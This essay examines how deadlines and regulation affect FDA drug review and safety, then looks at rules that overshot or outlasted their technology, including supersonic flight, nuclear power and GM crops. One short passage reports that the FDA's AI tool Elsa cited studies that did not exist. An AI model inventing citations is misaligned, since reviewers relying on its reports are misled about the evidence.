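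Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 approvals from 1979 onwards. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They were already falling slowly before the law, and would have reached 20.4 months by 2002 if that trend had continued. About six months of the ten-month fall can therefore be attributed to the law, and most of that came in its first five years.

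The FDA can meet the deadlines without approving a drug, by replying with a list of problems that the company then has to fix before applying again. In the law's first five years, only 14% of the standard drugs that eventually won approval did so within 12 months of applying.

The money and the deadlines arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each one shortened reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. The effect can't have stayed that large as the agency grew. The FDA's drug centre added about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005. At that rate, reviews would have become 45 months shorter, which is more time than they originally took.

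Deadlines had a different effect from extra staff, which could speed up reviews but can't explain why approvals bunched just before each deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this bunching in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After adjusting for staff numbers, they calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the new law, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it.

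### Are last-minute approvals more dangerous?

In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a drug as having such a problem if its maker withdrew it for safety reasons or it received a new boxed warning.

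The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. In July Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. His corrected figures were 15% and 5%. The FDA published its own list of the same number of drugs, in which those approved at other times also did better, but by a smaller margin.

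| Figures | 88 drugs approved just before a deadline | 226 other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's corrected count, withdrawn or warned | 15% | 5% |
| FDA, withdrawn | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA, new boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| FDA's list, counting each drug once | 15% | 10% |

The last row combines the FDA's two lists, since some drugs received a warning before their makers withdrew them. In that row, 13 of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, as did 23 of the 226 approved at other times. The two sides therefore came to agree about the drugs approved near the deadline, but they still disagree about how many of the others had problems.

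The answer depends partly on which warnings should count. Seven of the 23 other drugs were antidepressants or antipsychotics whose warnings the FDA issued for whole classes of drugs, old and new. A class-wide warning is little evidence of whether a reviewer rushed any one drug. But some last-minute drugs also received class-wide warnings. The diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos, for example, received new warnings on the same day in 2007.

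Neither difference in the FDA's figures was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced either one. But that doesn't show that haste is harmless. With only 11 withdrawals in total, the figures are compatible with a withdrawal risk near the deadline anywhere from a third lower to almost seven times higher.

In a 2012 study of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, Carpenter and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the number of existing drugs for that disease, the company's experience, the year and whether the review had priority. The odds of a boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are so rare that the second figure could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 32.

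Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers run short of time for final steps such as settling the label's wording and consulting outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. A sound drug can be dangerous if its label omits, for example, a warning not to take it with another medicine. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, but they found only weak evidence that this effect was larger for last-minute approvals.

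In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and a drug's later safety. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link between the two was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the economists worked for the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding.

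The comparison group contains very different kinds of review, which is a difficulty for both sides. On the FDA's list, 19 of the 23 troubled drugs approved at other times had gone through at least two rounds of review. The antibiotic Ketek took 49 months and three rounds, and still received a boxed warning. These drugs may have been harder to judge from the start, so their record can't be used to determine what an extra month would have done for a drug like Vioxx, which the FDA approved in the first round, just under its six-month limit.

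Deadlines clearly affect the timing of FDA drug approvals. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably carry some extra risk, since they did worse in every set of raw figures. But the claim that they are several times more dangerous depends on disputed choices about data and controls.

Some support comes from studying informal deadlines, which avoids the argument over the user-fee law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) looked at approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported deaths and hospitalisations, even compared with drugs for the same disease approved in the same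 year. The December drugs were no more novel than others.

Cohen and colleagues think officials are trying to finish pending applications before the year ends. The agency approved more drugs in December in years when it had approved few earlier on, and those drugs had even worse safety records. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or checking some drugs from the busiest periods again before they go on sale. Either remedy would add much less time than a longer review for every drug.

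### Watching drugs after approval

Some dangers appear only after many people have taken a drug for a long time. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, a 2002 study of 548 drugs approved over 25 years, found that 10.2% had received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. Because many of the drugs were still fairly new, it estimated that the share would reach 20% after 25 years on sale. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, but half of all the new warnings and withdrawals combined took more than seven years.

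This delay makes it hard to tell whether drugs became less safe after 1992. A study summarised by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the user-fee law later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in boxed warnings. One of its co-authors, Clark Nardinelli, was among the FDA economists who criticised Carpenter. A rise in warnings could also mean that the FDA had become better at finding problems.

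In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order companies to run new safety studies and change the labels of drugs already on sale. It also required the agency to build a system that searches medical records for signs of harm instead of waiting for doctors to report them. A review of 560 drugs found that the law made no significant difference to how soon the agency took its first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Two opposite effects could have left the average unchanged, since better monitoring would bring warnings forward while better initial reviews would make them rarer.

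Companies also have to finish the required follow-up studies, because early approval is worth the risk to patients only if someone then collects the missing evidence. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. One AIDS activist, quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, came to regret the campaign for speed because it had put toxic drugs on sale without rigorous proof that they worked.

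### Lives lost to delay and to haste

Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee law were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, while any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, the lower figures correspond to 180,000 years gained and 56,000 lost. The safety estimate is an upper limit because they attributed to the law all the harm from drugs that later left the market, including drugs that a slower agency would also have approved.

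But the limit depends on counting the harm correctly, and the counts came from voluntary reports to the FDA. Those reports attributed about 1,300 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004. In 2005, FDA safety officer David Graham and colleagues used patients' medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal, at least 39,000 people died. If each of them lost 16 years of life, the total loss was more than 600,000 years, which would reverse the result. Another FDA official objected that these deaths came from a model built on many assumptions.

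One harmful drug can cause more deaths than faster approval of many good drugs prevents. If the law brought a drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year to market six months sooner, it would save 500 lives. It would take 78 such drugs to offset 39,000 deaths from Vioxx. Those deaths count against faster review only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Otherwise, delay would only have moved them to later years.

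A slower review might have helped in the case of Vioxx. At its average pace from 1987 to 1992, about 28 months, the FDA would not have decided on the drug until March 2001, a year after a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. But the FDA might have accepted the maker's argument that the older drug protected the heart. It might also have decided before the trial ended, because it reviewed important drugs faster than average even before 1992.

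For most drugs, though, the old delays produced no such news. The FDA learns nothing while an application waits a year for a reviewer, and hiring more reviewers removes the wait without shortening the examination. A deadline without extra staff is more likely to shorten the examination itself. The case for charging companies fees to fund reviewers is therefore stronger than the case for strict deadlines, although Congress might not have obtained the money without promising companies faster reviews.

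Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but could not measure how many lives the same drugs saved. If regulators are generally too cautious, approving more drugs could do more good than harm, even with more side effects. They add that this would not justify relaxing standards only in December.

Slow reviews may also discourage companies from developing drugs, which was Peltzman's original concern. Chorniy and Bailey found that each additional three months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development for the same kind of illness. Part of this association could arise because drugs for difficult diseases are both harder to invent and slower to review.

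### Staff cuts, vouchers and AI

The FDA announced about 3,500 job cuts in 2025, and many other employees left or retired early. In November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open positions (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency was rebuilding its drug divisions, but companies were finding it harder to deal with. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's old estimate of 3.3 months of review time per 100 staff suggests that losses on this scale could slow reviews considerably. However, not every vacancy is for a reviewer, and the agency is much larger than when they measured the effect.

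While the FDA was losing staff, it also promised some companies much faster decisions. Under Commissioner Marty Makary's 2025 voucher scheme, the agency aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months. It chose drugs that matched five national priorities, and a council from several parts of the agency took part in the decisions. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a conference in Philadelphia.

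The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, while the health department maintained that it was continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). It is too early to judge how safe the drugs are. Even years of data on 22 drugs would reveal little about the scheme's effect on safety, because at the historical rate of 10%, about two of them would have serious problems anyway.

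Speeding up the research before an application could save more time than speeding up the review, since trials in people usually take several years and a review takes less than one. In 2026 the health department announced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up this research, partly because the United States was losing clinical trials to China. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, reported doubts that the plan would be enough.

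The FDA also hopes that AI will let fewer reviewers do more work. In June 2025 it gave staff a tool called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help check plans for trials. Its leaders cited a reviewer who had finished three days' work in minutes. A month later, CNN reported that some employees had found that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. These anecdotes don't establish whether Elsa makes reviews faster or more accurate, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The FDA could find out by giving the tool to some review teams before others and comparing how long their reviews take and how many errors a second reader finds.

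The agency may have to do this without a permanent head. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for a second time on 1 December 2026, and some analysts expect the FDA to go without a full-time commissioner until President Trump's term ends, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). The user fees also expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them, and Congress could use the renewal to change the deadlines attached to them.

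## Rules that came too early or stayed too strict

An FDA official may face a public inquiry for approving a harmful drug but is rarely criticized for holding back a good one. Regulators of aircraft, power stations and crops face similar pressures, and the restrictions they impose can last much longer than a slow drug review.

### Why restrictions overshoot

Suppose a new product will bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and cause net harm of 30 if it is not. Allowing it is worthwhile on average as long as the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the public blames the regulator for all of the harm but for only a tenth of any lost benefits, because people don't miss a product they have never used. The regulator will then block the product whenever the probability of harm is above about 3%. Products with a probability of harm between 3% and 25% will stay off the market, although society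 would gain from them on average.

Accidents add to this bias. Politicians demand stricter rules after a disaster, but hardly anyone demands looser ones after twenty years without one, partly because a good record could mean either that the rule works or that nobody needed it.

A rule can also become too strict without anyone changing it. Officials write rules around the technology they know, and may restrict an aircraft's speed to prevent noise. If engineers later design an aircraft that is both fast and quiet, the rule still limits its speed.

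Some companies may come to like a strict approval rule because it protects them from competition. A 2011 industry survey put the cost of bringing a new genetically modified crop trait to market at about $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. A large seed company can pay that, but a university or a small breeder usually can't. The firms that would gain most from repeal may not exist yet, so they can't lobby for it. Unless the law sets a date for review, an official also has to start the repeal and take the blame if something then goes wrong.

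Critics of regulation made most of the following cases famous. Each has a rival explanation that blames something other than the rule.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the FAA tested how much of this noise the public would accept by having jets produce around eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for about six months. By the end, 27% of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

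In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to prevent sonic booms, but it restricted speed instead because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. The agency also foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

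The 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land was a reasonable response to what people knew at the time, but it set no noise limit that a quieter aircraft could meet. Manufacturers had little reason to pay for a quiet design, because even a quiet aircraft could not carry passengers over land at supersonic speed, and without quiet aircraft the FAA had no basis for working out a limit. In 2003 a team from NASA and the manufacturer Northrop Grumman flew a fighter with a reshaped nose and measured a softer boom, but the ban did not change. The FAA proposed new noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and 2020 but finished neither. Both dealt with take-off and landing, so neither would have lifted the ban.

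Nobody has a good estimate of what the supersonic flight ban cost. The FAA estimates that repeal would save $2.4 million, but that covers only the paperwork of applying for special permission. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued in 2016 that the ban had stopped companies from starting with small supersonic jets and improving them over time.

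The main reply is that supersonic travel was a poor business even where it was legal. Airlines had taken out more than 70 options to buy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, but only 14 aircraft entered service. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, two months before the FAA published the ban, though the agency had proposed it in 1970 and they must have expected it. Flights over the ocean remained legal, yet no manufacturer built a successor for those routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation also estimated in 2018 that new supersonic aircraft would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary airliners.

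The ban probably discouraged some investment, because a manufacturer must spread billions of dollars of development costs over its sales, and losing the overland routes shrinks the market. But the unused ocean routes suggest that fuel and development costs would have kept supersonic travel rare even without the ban.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months late, and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*. It had not announced a final rule by the autumn. Congress was also considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, which Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* discusses.

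The proposal would let an airline fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure at ground level never exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. An aircraft can meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound, at a height where the warmer air below bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. The method works only up to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the speed of sound, depending on the weather, while an ordinary airliner flies at about 0.85.

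Faster aircraft with softened booms would still be illegal over land if the booms exceeded the limit. NASA has built a research aircraft, the X-59, to find out how much boom noise people will accept. The international standard for such aircraft is not due until 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait for it. But the agency must also set limits for take-off and landing noise before anyone can sell a new supersonic airliner. The President's order gives it until June 2027 to finish its permanent noise standards.

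### What made nuclear power expensive

Nuclear power stations in the United States became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Regulators added many safety rules in the same years, for good reasons. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled several safety systems. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Little radiation escaped, but the accident exposed serious weaknesses in training and control-room design.

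The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, after allowing for inflation. Much of the expense came from rule changes during construction, which forced builders to tear out finished work and start again. After the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator's new emergency rules required the Shoreham plant on Long Island to have a plan for evacuating the area. The county refused to take part, and the owner gave up the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion.

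A more detailed study attributes less of the cost increase to the rules. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke down the cost of American nuclear plants item by item. Over half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from what they called soft factors, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that. In recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

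These figures can't neatly separate the effects of regulation from those of management, because extra inspections and late design changes also leave workers idle, and each change does more damage on a badly managed project. American reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The same national regulator oversaw all of them, so differences in management, site and timing must have mattered a great deal. The study also found that costs fell in South Korea. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit, and that leaving out interest hides the cost of slow construction.

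Interest is a large part of the cost of a slow project. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of labour and materials, and the owner borrows and spends the money evenly until the plant opens.

| Construction time | Final cost at 5% interest | Final cost at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 12 years | $6.9 billion | $9.7 billion |

A seven-year delay adds $1.2 billion at the lower interest rate and $3.2 billion at the higher one, even if it creates no extra work. American interest rates were very high around 1980, just as the new rules were slowing construction. An analyst can attribute the extra $2 billion to the delay or to the interest rate, which is one reason estimates of the cost of regulation differ so much.

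Utilities also needed fewer plants than they had planned. Growth in American electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to less than half that after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, the five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Those orders might have survived if plants had been cheaper, but weak demand would have ended many of them whatever the rules were.

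### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

Safety rules can cause deaths if they lead a country to build fewer reactors and burn coal instead. American coal plants produced about 1,980 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2004, and their pollution caused an estimated 23,600 deaths that year, or roughly 12 per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal in 2004 would have saved about 94 lives that year. Fifty of the cancelled reactors would have saved about 4,700. If safety rules were responsible for a third of those cancellations, they would account for about 1,600 deaths a year.

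The one-third figure is only an assumption, and published estimates depend on similar guesses. Winter and Bullock write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, but show no calculation. In 2017 Peter Lang estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if it had kept growing and getting cheaper as fast as it did in its early years. Few technologies keep up their early pace for decades, so his estimate is better treated as an extreme upper limit. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the reactors countries did build prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

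Germany provides more direct evidence, though about closing plants rather than regulating them. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government quickly shut about half of the country's nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate which plants would have run without the shutdowns. In a 2019 working paper, they concluded that coal had replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. In a later version, they estimated the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, far more than any plausible saving from avoided accidents.

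A regulator has to weigh these losses against the accidents that safety rules prevented, which nobody can observe. Some version of the rules could also have been worth having, even if the actual version was much too expensive. The clearest mistake was to keep changing the requirements for half-built plants.

### Licensing reform

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to fix that mistake in 1989 by creating a single licence that settles most of the design before construction starts. The first new reactors to open under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were still late and over budget. The owners applied in 2008 and got their licence in 2012, but the second reactor did not open until 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started with an incomplete design and poor-quality parts, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

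Reform has sped up since Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 and President Trump issued Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. The order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation.

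Three smaller changes followed in the autumn. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use test data from reactors built under the Energy or War Department, provided they explain how the commercial version differs. It had proposed the rule on 2 April, less than seven months earlier, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Another rule covers hearings in which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, partly because they waited for the staff's technical review to end. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that they will now run alongside the review and should usually take about a year.

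The third change is riskier. An independent committee of experts has long advised the NRC on reactor safety, and the agency is now limiting the committee's reviews to new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). This saves time on familiar reactors, where outside experts have least to add. But someone has to decide in advance which questions are important, and that decision can be wrong, as it was with the 737 MAX.

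Licensing took four of the sixteen years at Vogtle. If the NRC had approved the plant in 18 months, the owners would have saved only about two and a half years and would not have avoided any of the construction overruns.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996. That year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. European trust in food regulators collapsed. After October 1998 the EU stopped approving GM crops, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, when it allowed imports of a type of GM sweetcorn.

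There was no good evidence at the time that the approved crops harmed anyone's health, and none has appeared since. In a 2010 review of 25 years of EU-funded research, the European Commission concluded that GM plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, though it did not judge whether the crops were safe.

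The environmental question was more open, and research during the halt helped to answer it. Between 2000 and 2002, British scientists planted GM and conventional crops side by side on more than 60 farms for each crop. The GM varieties tolerated powerful weedkillers. Fields of GM sugar beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, seeds and butterflies than conventional fields, while GM maize fields had more weeds. The weedkillers, rather than the altered genes, caused these differences.

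Matty Demont, Justus Wesseler and Eric Tollens (2004) weighed the benefits lost during the halt against the value of keeping the option to decide later. They estimated that keeping GM sugar beet out of the EU cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits, but that waiting was still the right choice if the average household would pay about €1 a year to avoid permanent damage. Given the British trials, some Europeans might have paid that small sum to protect butterflies, although damage to a field's wildlife may not be permanent.

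A later study of several crops, by Julian Park and colleagues (2011), estimated that EU restrictions on GM crops cost farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 1% of the value of the EU's crops. The estimate depends on farmers being able to sell the GM crops they grew. But by 1999 large supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients from their own brands because customers didn't want them, so some of the loss would have occurred even without the halt.

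The estimates leave out crops that nobody developed. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and many companies cancelled research or moved it abroad. Those missing crops could be the largest loss from the halt, but nobody can estimate their value.

### The new law on gene-edited plants

Approvals resumed under laws from 2001 and 2003 that dealt mainly with plants carrying genes from other species. Gene editing instead lets breeders make small changes to a plant's own DNA. The best-known method, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law covered gene-edited plants. Plants altered with radiation or chemicals remained exempt, although those methods change DNA at random, because people had used them safely for decades.

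A 2021 Commission study concluded that the old rules did not suit gene-edited plants, partly because they were hard to enforce. If an edit produces the same DNA as a natural mutation, no laboratory test can tell the two apart, so inspectors can't reliably find out who is breaking the law.

On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), which divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding. Authorities check each one against limits on the number and size of its genetic changes, then treat it as an ordinary plant. Category 2 contains the rest, which still need approval under the GM rules. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide always belong in category 2, because growing them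 can harm wildlife even if the edit is small.

The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to decide what breeders must submit. Until the new law applies, the old GM rules cover every gene-edited plant, so the correction will have taken ten years from the court's ruling.

Critics think Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 loosens the rules too much. *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (Robinson and Antoniou, 2026) argues that the criteria for category 1 are inadequate by themselves. One small change to a gene can indeed have a large effect on a plant, but so can the random changes that breeders have long made without special approval. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say the law leaves farmers, consumers and breeders unprotected. Supporters of gene editing see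 a different gap. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024), a review revised after the vote, points out that the EU still has no comparable route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

### A law about tape recorders

Record companies in the 1980s feared digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of music at home. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every digital music recorder sold in the United States to contain a circuit that blocked copies of copies. It also required manufacturers to pay the music industry 2% of the price of each recorder and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs.

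Congress left ordinary computers out of the act, partly because the computer industry objected. Within a few years people were copying music on computers instead, and Winter and Bullock say the act was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. In 1998 a company began selling the Rio, a pocket player for music files. The record industry sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover the Rio because it copied music from a computer.

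The act may have made digital tape less attractive to American buyers, though the recorders were expensive anyway. Its main failure was doing almost nothing about the copying that worried the record companies. A law written around one device can be too strict on that device and too lenient on whatever replaces it. The act did give consumers lasting protection from lawsuits over some kinds of private copying.

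### Did the red flag hold back the British car?

The British Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam engines on roads to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The engines weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk in front. In 1896 it freed vehicles under three tons from these rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour, which officials then cut to 12.

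According to a popular story, these laws cost Britain the lead in making cars. Before Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, they could have done so only by holding back light steam vehicles, and there is some evidence that they did. In 1881 a court ruled that a steam tricycle was legally a locomotive, so its rider had to follow rules meant for engines many times heavier. The law also seems to have influenced investors. Britain's Daimler company, one of the country's first carmakers, started in January 1896, when Parliament was expected to change the law.

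Other facts weaken the claim that the 1865 law held back Britain's car industry. Steam coaches had carried paying passengers in Britain in the 1830s, but high road tolls and competition from railways had put them out of business long before 1865. The United States had no national law of this kind, yet its car industry also started only in the mid-1890s. British engineers were busy with a bicycle boom at the time. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year, against about 45,000 in France and nearly half a million in the United States. The American lead came mostly from mass production for a much larger market, so the old law can hardly explain it.

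The Acts probably delayed British carmaking by a few years, and by ten at most. They may have kept Britain from starting early, but not from gaining a lasting place in the industry.

### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

A rule was a mistake from the start if officials already knew enough to write a better one. By that test, the 1865 limit of 2 miles per hour in towns was probably a mistake, since it is slower than walking and an 1861 act had allowed 5. When Congress exempted computers in 1992, it already knew they could copy digital files. European governments had some reason to wait for the British trials before approving GM beet, but no comparable reason to stop approving every other GM crop.

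Other rules made sense at first and then stopped fitting the technology.

| Rule | Made | Early sign that it no longer fitted | Changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British rules for road locomotives, applied to light vehicles | 1865 | Steam tricycle, 1881 | 1896 | 15 years |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Test of a softer boom, 2003 | Repeal proposed in 2026 | 23 years so far |
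| EU rules for GM plants, applied to gene-edited ones | 2001 | CRISPR, 2012 | 2028 | 16 years |

The length of the delay depends on which event is taken as the sign that a rule is outdated. If the ban on supersonic flight became outdated only when a private company flew without a boom reaching the ground, which happened in 2025, then the government has responded quickly. A critic would answer that the flight came so late because of the ban.

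Some mistakes in nuclear regulation were avoidable at the time, and others were not. Regulators knew in the 1970s that rebuilding half-finished plants was expensive, and they could have settled more of the requirements before construction began. They could not have known how many people coal smoke was killing, because the best evidence on fine soot arrived in the 1990s. That evidence considerably strengthened the case for nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was not required to consider it, because its job was to judge the safety of reactors, not of the coal plants that ran in their place.

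## Rules built to be revised

The ban on supersonic flight over land and the EU's rules for gene-edited plants stayed in force after the facts behind them changed, partly because no official had to review them. Under adaptive regulation, a government acts early with a limited rule, gathers evidence while the rule is in force, then tightens or loosens it by a procedure it chose at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is one version of this.

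### What the procedure needs

Suppose a city lets a company run 500 delivery robots on its pavements for a year. If hospitals treat fewer than ten people hit by the robots, the company may run 2,000. If they treat ten or more, the company must remove the robots. The end of the year triggers the decision, and the data come from hospitals, which the company doesn't control. The city also needs someone to judge the data, such as a panel of doctors who decide whether a robot caused each injury, and an official who can change the limit without a new law.

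The first year also has to produce enough evidence. Suppose safe robots would injure five people a year on average and dangerous ones 15. If the injuries are independent, the city has about a 3% chance of removing safe robots and a 7% chance of expanding dangerous ones. With only 50 robots, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.5. Even if the city removed the robots after two injuries, it would have a 9% chance of removing safe robots and a 56% chance of expanding dangerous ones.

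### Tightening: the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks these gases down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out unchanged each time.

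Several governments acted anyway, starting with the least important use of CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada passed similar bans. Spray cans used about half of all CFCs, and manufacturers could switch to cheap alternatives such as butane. But refrigerators, foams and electronics factories used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. The US National Academy of Sciences also cut its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, which made further limits seem less urgent.

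In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their stations had fallen by about a third. Models had not predicted this ozone hole, and scientists disagreed about its cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) before the dispute was settled, and agreed only to freeze CFC use and later halve it.

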